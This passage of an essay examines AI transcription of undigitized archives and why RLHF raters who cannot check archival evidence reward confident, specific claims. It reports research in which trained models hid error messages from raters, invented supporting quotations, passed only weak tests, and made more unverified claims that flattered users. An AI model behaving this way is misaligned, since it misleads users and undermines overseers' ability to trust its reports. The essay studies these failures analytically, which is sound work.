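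Nine of ten openly available models corrected the sums far more often than that. GPT-6 Luna did so in 3.4% of its readings, or 31 times, when about four would be expected by chance. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.2%, also more than chance would explain, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 1.1%, which was too few cases to rule out chance. When reading whole sums, the ten open models also corrected digits that they had read properly when asked about the digit alone, so difficulty recognizing digits doesn't fully explain the errors.

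This would matter for the claim about Pell, who supposedly altered the tonnage book. A total that doesn't match its column might be the best surviving evidence of the alteration. A model that corrected the total would remove that evidence from the transcription, and readers would have no reason to open the image.

Unusual text can also cause errors in the normal text around it. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) reports that corrupting 5% of the characters on a page raised errors in the untouched rest by up to 7.3 times. Old spellings and clerks' abbreviations might have a similar effect. Safety training may also lead models to change text. Brumfield and Brumfield, in *Combining human and artificial intelligence in today's archives*, describe a model that turned "news on the cotton market" into "news on the farm", apparently to avoid a racist connotation.

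Running an older program alongside the language model and checking the image wherever they disagree looks promising, since the two seem to fail in different places. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining them but say this needs more testing. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's results also suggest cropping the image to a doubtful name and asking about it by itself. With either method, a person still needs to compare the important words with the page.

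### Why extra copies of a model don't help much

The 0.73% limit for three volunteers does not apply to three runs of a model. When its settings allow no random variation, Gemini 3 Pro transcribes an image almost identically every time. If it wrongly reads "Bell" once, it will probably read "Bell" three times, so the majority is wrong as often as a single run. More randomness would make the runs differ, but it would not make their mistakes independent.

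Suppose every reader misreads the same 4% of words in the same way, and independent slips raise each reader's total error rate to 5%. A majority vote among three readers would then be wrong on about 4% of words, and a vote among a hundred would do no better.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If N readers are each right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two readers' results, the variance of the share who are right is

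p(1 − p) ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

N correlated readers therefore carry about as much information as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, three readers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

Different companies' models also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because there were so few wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Reading handwriting is a different task, though. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), choosing a more varied group of models reduced wrong answers on all ten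 tests, but by at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

Comparing models probably works better for catching invented words than for catching corrections to the original text. Gardella and colleagues found that different models invented different words for the same unreadable patch, so a comparison would have exposed the invention. When a legible page contains something odd, such as a wrong sum, models are more likely to make the same correction.

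### Text for finding, images for checking

NARA's largest reported use of AI transcription so far is probably on the 2.3 million pages of Revolutionary War pension files. By the People would need about 16 years to transcribe that many. Veterans and their widows had to describe their service and families to get a pension, so a name search is valuable even if the transcripts contain mistakes.

If a search turns up a page, the reader can compare the text with the image, so a false match wastes only a minute. A name that the search misses does more harm because the reader never learns that it was missed.

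NARA's performance report gives no error rate for the text. Reviewing every page at the speed of Transcribe Bentham's staff would take about 90,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing a random sample of 400 pages would take about 16 hours and give a fair idea of how often names in the text are wrong.

The same approach could work for many other scanned records. PARES, the Spanish government's archive website, has over a million images, including registers of the medieval Crown of Aragon that nobody has transcribed at scale. The University of New Mexico's *Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow* describes how a researcher can transcribe a register with AI in about 12 hours. For a register of 300 leaves, that is about 2.4 minutes a leaf.

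Better search can make up for some of the errors. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) used language models to clean up the text of scanned Swiss newspapers, which cut character errors by up to 44.5%. They also replaced keyword search with a search for passages similar in meaning to the query, and a standard score for ranking relevant results rose from 66% to 87%. But newspapers are printed, and searching by meaning would help less with a name like Pell.

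### Ninety-seven years, or longer

Scanning is much harder to speed up. NARA has more than 13 billion pages, of which 326 million were online at the end of fiscal 2024 and 455 million a year later. If it kept adding 129 million a year, putting the remaining 12.5 billion online would take about 97 years.

That was an unusually good year. NARA added an average of 76 million pages a year between 2021 and 2025, and at that rate the rest would take about 165 years. NARA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets targets of 500 million pages by September 2026 and 750 million by September 2030, which works out to about 62 million a year between those dates. NARA beat its 2025 target by 35 million pages, so it may beat these too. But if it only meets them, less than 6% of its present holdings will be online in 2030.

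All of these estimates assume that the holdings stop growing, but NARA receives about 100,000 cubic feet of new archival records a year, not counting electronic ones. Its 13 billion pages fill roughly 5.4 million cubic feet, so a year's new records could contain about 240 million pages, nearly twice what it put online in 2025. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the space that classified records take up. The flow of paper should eventually shrink as federal agencies switch to electronic records, but for now the number of pages that aren't online is probably still rising.

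AI does little about this. At one cent a page, transcribing the 129 million pages from 2025 would cost about $1.3 million, which a large archive could plausibly afford. But someone still has to fetch each box, remove the staples and turn the pages under a camera.

### Scanning on request

An archive doesn't have to scan everything to make a particular claim checkable. NARA digitizes records on demand as part of answering enquiries and orders for copies. Most boxes may go decades without a request, so it makes sense to start with the ones people ask for.

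For Pell, someone could order a scan of the volume of outgoing letters for 1846. At the prices of The National Archives in Kew, scanning a 400-page volume would cost about £618, and running the images through a model like Gemini 3 Pro would add about $4. If the archive then put the scans online, the next person with a question about the port that year could check it for free. But the first customer would have paid for everyone, and the same problem leaves too few people paying for fact-checks. Archives or their funders could encourage more of these orders by sharing the cost of any scan that the customer lets them publish.

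Scanning on request only works once someone knows roughly what to ask for. It is a good way to confirm a letter with a date and a reference, but it won't easily reveal that the letter is in another series. Single orders also cost more per page than scanning a shelf in order, because staff have to find and return each box separately.

### What goes online first

NARA's plan gives priority to records "of high interest to the American people" and to those that presidents or Congress have told the agency to release. This is a reasonable way to spend public money, and it brings online the records most people will look for. But the records online are then a poor sample of the whole archive.

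Later stages can increase the bias. Volunteers prefer family letters to drafts on philosophy, and machines transcribe nineteenth-century English more accurately than early modern German. A popular English collection may be scanned, transcribed and reviewed before anyone has photographed a less popular one.

Anyone who judges a chatbot by the archival claims they can check online will therefore test it mostly on popular records. It may do better on these than on other records, because its training data could include the same transcriptions. The bias toward popular records can also mislead people about the past. Someone who searches for women in the pension files may find many of them listed as soldiers' widows, because that was why the government recorded their names. A woman who ran a shop in the same town may appear only in a tax list that nobody has scanned.

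## What does a rating measure when the rater cannot see the evidence?

Most archival records will stay offline for decades, so raters will keep judging claims whose evidence they can't open. For example, a rater might see two answers to a question about the Bristol customs service. The first is that the Collector dismissed Thomas Pell in March 1846, with a citation to box 212. The second is that the model can't confirm any dismissal, with a suggestion to write to the archive. If the rater picks the first, the developer gains another piece of training data, but the choice adds no information about whether the records in box 212 support the claim.

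### From a choice to a reward

In RLHF, choices like this one train the reward model, whose scores then train the main model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method, also describes how developers first train the main model to imitate good answers that people have written, and later penalise it for drifting too far from how it answered after that first training.

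The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the rewards are equal, the probability that raters prefer A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 and 88% if A leads by 2. Conversely, if raters prefer A with probability p, then A's lead is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), called the log-odds. The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

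The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense, let alone true. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which has the same title as the survey, calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

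The reward model is often a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. It receives the question and the answer, but not the letter about Pell or any note of whether the rater looked for it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects ratings but that the reward model doesn't receive "hidden context". One of their examples is a rater's income, which could affect whether advice about student grants seems useful. Whether a rater has checked an archive is also hidden context. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate. That average therefore combines the choices of raters who checked and raters who didn't.

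Training the main model then turns differences in reward into differences in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a known formula for the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high rewards. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how a modest lead in reward can become a large change in what the model writes.

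### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Raters sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, treat such mistakes as random flips. If careful raters would prefer an answer with probability p, and each choice flips with probability ε, the answer wins with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Suppose careful raters prefer an answer 80% of the time and one choice in five flips. The answer then wins 68% of comparisons, and its lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The lead stays positive as long as fewer than half of the choices flip.

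More data can make up for the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They correct for a known flip rate, ε, and prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. The limit grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. Compared with no flips, keeping the same limit takes about 2.8 times as many ratings when 20% of choices flip, and 25 times as many when 40% do.

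Experiments also suggest that reward models perform well despite random mistakes in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted scored 80.4% on a standard test, close to the result with clean data. With entirely random labels it scored 53.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found reward models fairly robust to flipped choices. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance still followed the same trend with increasing data, even though 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions.

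These results don't help with a mistake that raters share. If raters who can't check prefer the answer about Pell because it has a name, a date and a box number, collecting more of their ratings only measures that preference more precisely.

Shapira and colleagues analyse a shared preference of this kind in the case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They compare answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the user, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when that average is positive. Light training to raise those scores then makes agreement more common. The reward model is working as designed when this happens, because it is built to predict what raters prefer.

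The argument needs only a yes-or-no label for the behaviour, so we could replace "agrees with the user" with "gives a specific archival reference". The mathematics would still hold, but it doesn't establish whether raters prefer such references. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to another source of bias, changes in the rater's state.

### How many claims would raters have to check?

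Suppose specific claims like the one about Pell are true 30% of the time. Raters who can't check prefer them to an abstention 70% of the time, whether or not they are true. Raters who do check prefer them only when they are true. If raters check a share c of the comparisons, the specific answer wins

0.7 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × c = 0.7 − 0.4c

of the time. These numbers are invented. The last column of the table uses the ideal training formula, with β set at 5 and a model that originally gives the specific answer 10% of the time and abstains otherwise.

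| Share checked | Specific answer wins | Its lead in reward | Specific answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 0.85 | 88% |
| 2% | 69.2% | 0.81 | 86% |
| 10% | 66.0% | 0.66 | 75% |
| 25% | 60.0% | 0.41 | 46% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 10% |
| 100% | 30.0% | −0.85 | 0.2% |

Raters would have to check more than half of the comparisons before the reward model favoured abstention. If each claim takes a two-hour search at Kew, that much checking is far beyond any plausible budget. Checking 2% barely changes the result. A model that used to abstain nine times out of ten now gives a specific answer 86% of the time, and most of those answers are false.

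The threshold depends on both starting percentages. If only 10% of the claims were true, raters would have to check a third of the comparisons. If raters preferred the specific answer 90% of the time when they didn't check, they would have to check two-thirds. If 60% of the claims were true, the specific answer would win even if raters checked every comparison. That may be the wrong outcome for a historian, who could lose more from a false reference than they gain from a true one. A choice between two answers doesn't record how much worse the losing answer was.

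The example also assumes that every rating counts equally, that the checked comparisons are a random sample, and that a check always settles whether the claim is true. Its most important assumption is that the reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, so it has to give them all the same score.

If the reward model can instead tell true claims from false ones perfectly, true claims win 0.7 + 0.3c of comparisons against abstentions and false ones win 0.7 − 0.7c, where c is the share of comparisons that raters check. When raters check 2%, true claims win 70.6% and false ones win 68.6%. The reward model then scores true claims slightly higher, but it still scores false claims above abstentions. Raters would have to check 29% of comparisons to change that. Telling the claims apart helps less than one might expect because the reward model learns from raters' choices, and most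 of these raters choose false claims as readily as true ones.

Checking can even make things worse if raters don't count a failed search against the claim. As with a real search for Pell, if a rater finds nothing in box 212, the letter may still be elsewhere. Suppose raters who find the letter always choose the specific answer, and raters who find nothing choose it 70% of the time, as they would without checking. The specific answer then wins 79% of the checked comparisons, compared with 70% of the unchecked ones. Developers would need to tell raters what to do when a search fails.

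The result also depends on which claims raters check. Suppose they check 80% of claims about online records and 2% of claims about paper records. Specific answers then win 38% of comparisons about online records and 69.2% of those about paper ones. If the reward model can predict from the question whether the records are online or on paper, the main model could learn to give cautious answers about online records and keep inventing details about paper ones. A developer who tested it only on online records would see only the cautious answers.

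The strength of training can also matter. Shapira and colleagues point out that strong training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, even if they are rare. Suppose half of the model's specific answers are crude inventions that score 2 below an abstention, and half are polished ones that score 0.81 above it. The average specific answer then scores worse than an abstention. With the training strength β at 0.5, training lowers the share of specific answers from 10% to 9.4%. With β at 5, it raises their share to 76%, nearly all of them polished. Raters who catch only the crude inventions may therefore be training the model to write polished ones.

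Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a behaviour more common. In the table's example with 2% checked, the developer would subtract 0.81 from the score of every specific archival answer. The developer would only need to recognise which answers make such claims, not know which claims are true. But the penalty would apply equally to true and false claims, and the model would still give specific answers as often as it did before training.

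### When the rater sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for raters who see only part of what happened. In the paper's model, the rater forms a belief about the rest and rates the outcome by how good it probably was. Standard RLHF treats these ratings as if the rater had seen everything, so given enough comparisons, it trains the AI to maximise how good its work looks to the rater, which can differ from how good the work is.

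One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software. It has installed one package and can try to install a second, with the option of hiding any error message. If the log mentions only the first package, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried the second, failed and hid the error. A visible failure costs 5 points and a hidden one costs 5 + r, because the rater dislikes hidden errors. If the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability q, the short log looks worse by q × (5 + r) points. When the second installation is worth attempting, hiding its errors pays if

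q < 5 ÷ (5 + r).

If r is 1, hiding errors remains advantageous unless the rater is at least 83% sure that a short log conceals a failure.

Lang and colleagues measure how much the rater overestimates the value of the agent's work on average, and how much the rater underestimates it. They then define two kinds of failure by comparing a trained model with the best possible one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the trained model's work by more, and the work looks better to the rater.
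- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the trained model's work by less, but the work is actually worse.

The reply about Pell can be a case of deceptive inflation. Suppose a true claim is worth 1, a false one −1 and an abstention 0. If 30% of such claims are true, a specific answer is worth −0.4 on average, so the model should abstain. But raters who see only the text think the claim has a 60% chance of being true, so they value it at 0.2. Training therefore favours the specific answer, and the average overestimate rises from 0 to 0.84. The definition doesn't require the model to know that the letter is missing. Whether the letter exists plays the same role here as whether the installation happens to succeed.

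Overjustification could happen when the claim is true. Suppose a published history quotes the letter, and the model gives the correct reference in one line. That answer is worth 1, but a wary rater again thinks it has only a 60% chance of being true, so they value it at 0.2. A longer answer reproduces five pages of the book and links to a scan. This convinces the rater, but the reader has to search the pages for the one line they wanted, so the answer is worth only 0.7. Training favours the long answer because the rater values it at 0.7 and the short one at 0.2.

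The theorem applies when RLHF ranks its favoured model above the truly best one. The favoured model must then show at least one of these failures. The theorem doesn't establish that RLHF always goes wrong or how much harm results. There is no problem if raters still rank answers correctly despite having incomplete information.

One of the proof's main assumptions is that the same events always look the same to the rater, which is reasonable when the rater sees the full text of an answer. Another is that the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the value the rater expects. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't behave this way, but they think the assumption is optimistic and that practical problems could be at least as bad. The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons, so too little data can't explain the failures.

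The remaining condition is that the rater doesn't know how the model tends to behave. A perfectly rational rater who did know could give correct feedback without seeing the evidence. In the archival example, a rater who knew that 70% of the model's claims about unscanned letters were false would prefer the abstention without opening box 212. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and no rater will know a model's tendencies exactly. But even a rough error rate, measured by checking a sample of archival claims, might correct much of the raters' misplaced trust.

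Telling raters to be more suspicious could replace one failure with the other. In one version of the software example, the agent should stop after the first package, but a suspicious rater takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so training favours a visible attempt at a risky installation. Raters who distrust every box number would also mark down true references, and the model might learn to bury them in supporting material.

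### Correcting for what raters believe

A developer who knew what raters believed could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulations. Standard RLHF failed in all four, and the corrected version found the best behaviour in three.

The correction can fail because ratings may not contain enough information. Suppose the developer knows that raters give the claim about Pell a 60% chance of being true, and their choices imply that it looks worth 0.2. The developer can then write

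0.6 × value of a true claim + 0.4 × value of a false claim = 0.2.

Values of 1 and −1 fit this equation, but so do −1 and 2. The second pair would mean that raters prefer false claims, and more ratings of the same kind can't rule it out.

In an example from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), evaluators overlook a security flaw in a piece of code and rate the code well, so their ratings are consistent with liking security flaws. Adding one piece of code in which they notice such a flaw removes the ambiguity, as long as the developer knows what they believed about each piece. For archival claims, the added case could be a false claim about a record the rater can open. If the rating shows that a false claim is worth −1, the equation gives 1 for a true one.

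Ratings show what raters value, but not what is in an undigitized archive. When a software agent hides an error, the computer can still keep a record of it, so a corrected reward could penalise the agent. But the training process has no access to an unscanned letter. The developer would know how large the penalty for a false claim should be, but not which claims to penalise.

Later work has similar limits. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that modelling evaluators' beliefs requires either having the truth for each task or being able to measure those beliefs. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to raters who must predict how advice will turn out, and show them a simulated outcome before they rate. That could work for advice about buying a television, but a simulated visit to Kew would have to be based on a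 guess about what the letter said.

### Is a rating meant to be evidence?

A rater could fairly object that they were asked only which answer was better, not whether the letter exists. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that ratings can play. Under the extension model, raters stand in for the developer and choose what the developer would have chosen. Under the evidence model, they provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system should behave.

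Coyne recommends the evidence model for factual accuracy and says raters then need a basis for their judgment, such as first-hand knowledge, testimony or expertise. A rater who has read the letter about Pell has first-hand knowledge, and one who has heard from the archivist has testimony. A historian of the customs service who has done neither has expertise, but can judge only whether the story is plausible.

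The other two models can't establish whether the claim about Pell is true. A developer who hasn't seen the letter has no informed judgment for raters to extend, and a representative panel of the public has no authority over what happened in 1846. But both models could help decide how confident a chatbot should be before it makes such a claim. A single choice between the answer about Pell and the abstention mixes that question with whether the claim is true.

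In the worked example, the ratings contain little evidence. A specific claim has a 30% chance of being true before anyone rates it. If raters check 2% of comparisons and one rater prefers the claim, the chance rises to 30.6%. Expert raters might do better even without checking. If historians preferred true claims 75% of the time and false ones 65% of the time, one historian's preference for the claim would raise the chance to 33%.

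Asking more people doesn't help when each is wrong more often than right. Coyne notes that reasoning like Condorcet's jury theorem can justify majority voting on facts, but that theorem applies only when voters are usually right. The unchecked raters in the example choose the better answer only 42% of the time. If three of them vote independently, the majority is right 39% of the time. A very large panel would be right only 30% of the time because it would nearly always choose the specific answer.

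Developers have differed over what ratings are for. Coyne reads OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, as an example of extension. The OpenAI researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them. Agreement with the researchers is a poor test of who can reliably judge archival claims unless the researchers have seen the records. Anthropic's early work, also from 2022, was closer to the evidence model. Its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the variety of their judgments.

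Vague instructions can mix the roles. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that this left it unclear whose standard they should apply. One rater might choose the answer about Pell as more helpful while another chooses the abstention as more truthful, and the reward model would treat both choices as the same kind of preference. Coyne also warns about developers whose public descriptions don't match what their raters do. For example, a company might advertise expert checks of its historical answers when the experts had only compared how the answers read.

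Coyne mainly recommends collecting separate ratings for different qualities and choosing suitable raters for each. For archival claims, a developer could ask one person which answer is clearer, and ask about accuracy only if someone has seen the record. The data would then include the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context without asking about it, by estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. That may not work when checks are rare. In the worked example, checking 2% of comparisons raises the share of votes for abstention only from 30% to 30.8%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

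Separate ratings cost more to collect and process, and the developer still has to decide how to combine them. If an unchecked answer gets no accuracy rating, the reply about Pell can still win on its other ratings.

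## Does training on such ratings make models less truthful?

Formulas can show how a preference for specific answers would spread through training, but not whether it does in practice. Nobody seems to have tested this by training a model on ratings of archival claims. In the closest experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, but the raters lacked the time, expertise or facts to work them out. The researchers could therefore count how many wrong answers the raters approved, which isn't possible for letters that nobody has read. Applying any of these results to Thomas Pell requires a further argument.

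### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied which errors raters notice. They had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, then paid crowdworkers to mark the errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers had told the models to write some answers cautiously and others with authority, but the workers didn't know this. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers carefully themselves.

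| Style of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had about twice the error rate of the cautious ones, but the workers marked errors in less than a third as many. The 300 answers covered five styles, so each of the researchers' rates comes from at most 60 answers and could be off by ten points. An error of that size is far too small to explain the difference between 2.2% and 24.6%.

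One likely reason is that the workers had little time to look anything up. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Telling raters to check facts may therefore not do much unless they are paid for the time it takes.

Hosking and colleagues also asked a separate group of workers to score answers from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought mattered. Refusing a request lowered the score more than any other kind of error, and factual errors lowered it much less. A rater might see an abstention about Pell as a refusal. But these workers were judging refusals of ordinary requests, such as how to make sloe gin, and they might be more forgiving if a model explained that nobody had scanned the letter.

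The study has only weak evidence on how training on such ratings affects models. Llama 2 13B, which its developer had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary, since the models differed in other ways. Command 52B earned good scores with less assertive wording, so a developer may be able to improve answers without making them sound more certain.

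### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had the same kinds of raters judge a model's answers before and after training. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Then 35 people with experience of this kind of reading had three minutes each to decide whether the answer was right. They could read the story, but the stories averaged about 3,700 words, which would take most people 15 minutes. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

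The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one that had learned from chatbot users' general preferences. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which is roughly how the students judged them.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
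|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward from easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the answers, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. In one case, the raters' judgments were less accurate than chance. They don't seem to have become careless, because they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

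The story model invented evidence both before and after training, but raters found the later inventions more convincing. In one example, the trained model made up quotations full of statistics, and the rater gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. That rater could have looked for them in the text, but a rater judging the reply about Pell has no text to search.

In the programming experiment, raters did check the programs, but only with a few simple tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. Similarly, a rater checking an archival citation might look up box 212 in the catalogue, see that it exists and stop there. Training on that check would reward the model for citing real boxes, even if they didn't support its claims. The result might look like the articles Wiki Education reviewed, where most of the sources existed but didn't contain the claims, although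 nobody has shown that ratings caused that pattern.

### The story the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the story experiment. They examined the code and found that training had cut the stories off after less than a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all. When they repeated the training, the resulting model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

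Chandna and colleagues consider these major bugs. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on being right, it can only learn to sound right. They accept that human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training has that effect.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could take in that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they took most of the story away again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing but didn't fall as it had in the original set-up.

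Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't read long documents either. But their paper doesn't mention this, and a developer training a model to answer questions about stories would normally supply the stories. The objection seems right for ordinary RLHF, but it is incomplete because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human ratings. People in the original study did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained, but it was trained under unusual conditions.

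Those conditions are normal for an archival claim. No developer can give a reward model the letter about Pell, so the most relevant comparison is between the two reruns. The one with the text ended at 72%, and the one without it ended at about 50%. The model learned almost nothing about which answers were right from feedback that didn't depend on the text.

This doesn't establish that such feedback makes a model worse. The story task could hardly have shown that, because it had only two possible answers and guessing would be right half the time. A chatbot answering a question about Pell can invent any number of stories or say that it doesn't know. Any harm from training would probably appear as the model saying "I don't know" less often, which the story task couldn't measure because the model had to choose an answer.

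### When the model doesn't know either

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a chatbot on a task where it could admit ignorance. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard to whether they are true. The chatbot advised shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shoppers could see only the prices. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios, the chatbot's product information didn't specify the feature, so the honest answer was that it didn't know.

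The table shows what one small model, Llama-3-8b, told shoppers before and after RLHF.

| What the product information said | Claimed the product had the feature | Said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| It doesn't have the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

The middle row shows the closest published parallel to the claim about Pell. Neither the chatbot nor the shopper has the fact, and the chatbot can either give a specific, welcome answer or abstain. Before training, most responses in these cases acknowledged that the fact was unknown, but afterwards fewer than one in ten did.

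The training doesn't seem to have confused the model about the products, but afterward its statements to shoppers followed its beliefs much less closely. The researchers estimated those beliefs from the probabilities the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. If the same thing happened with archival claims, a developer might be able to detect it, even without the records, by comparing the model's claims with its estimated beliefs.

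Liang and colleagues also counted unverified claims, which they define as confident assertions without evidence or credible support. These rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios, where training took place, but by only 9.4% in a set of scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and 4.2% on political questions. Another language model counted the claims. It matched the majority verdict of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the humans often disagreed with each other.

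The biggest weakness is that the "human" feedback came from a language model. *RLHS*, an earlier paper by Liang and colleagues, describes how a larger model played the shopper, decided what to buy and chose between two conversations. The training used 10,000 of these choices, all about shopping. Real people might have been harder to fool, and a commercial chatbot learns from ratings on many subjects, some of which reward admitting ignorance.

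*RLHS* includes a test on 200 real people, who used the finished chatbots but didn't train them. They rated a chatbot trained on immediate feedback at 3.74 out of 5 before they learned whether the product met their requirement, and 2.65 afterwards. A second chatbot, trained on feedback that the simulated shopper gave after seeing how the purchase turned out, scored 3.69 before and 3.71 after. On the study's scale, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off on average buying nothing.

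The initial ratings, 3.74 and 3.69, barely reflected the difference. Someone who asks about Pell would have to wait about ten weeks for a search at Kew before giving a similarly informed second rating. Hardly any chatbot users will commission such a search.

### What raters have time to check

Reports based on leaked guidelines and interviews give some idea of how commercial raters work. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that raters for Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. In some cases they were told to grade answers from what they already knew or a "quick web search". The guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

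Gemini's raters appear to have had better conditions, but their time was still tight. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a Guardian report, quotes a rater whose time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time the rater had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that raters at the same contractor earned $16 to $21 an hour, so a 15-minute task cost $4 to $5.25 in wages.

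A rater who has 15 minutes per task and works at the speed of JSFactCheckBench's annotators could check five claims, fewer than half the claims in an average answer from that study. A single two-hour search at Kew takes as long as eight of these tasks.

Google also changed its instructions for subjects that raters don't know. In its earlier guidelines, which Android Authority quotes, Google told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that Google later told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. They could still skip a prompt that was missing a lot of information or involved certain harmful content.

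That rule fits archival claims badly. A rater can understand the whole reply about Pell without knowing whether it is true. A note would help only if somebody kept it with the rating and used it in training. Letting raters skip such claims would keep their guesses out of the data, but the reward model would still have to score the claims, probably by their resemblance to answers that raters had judged.

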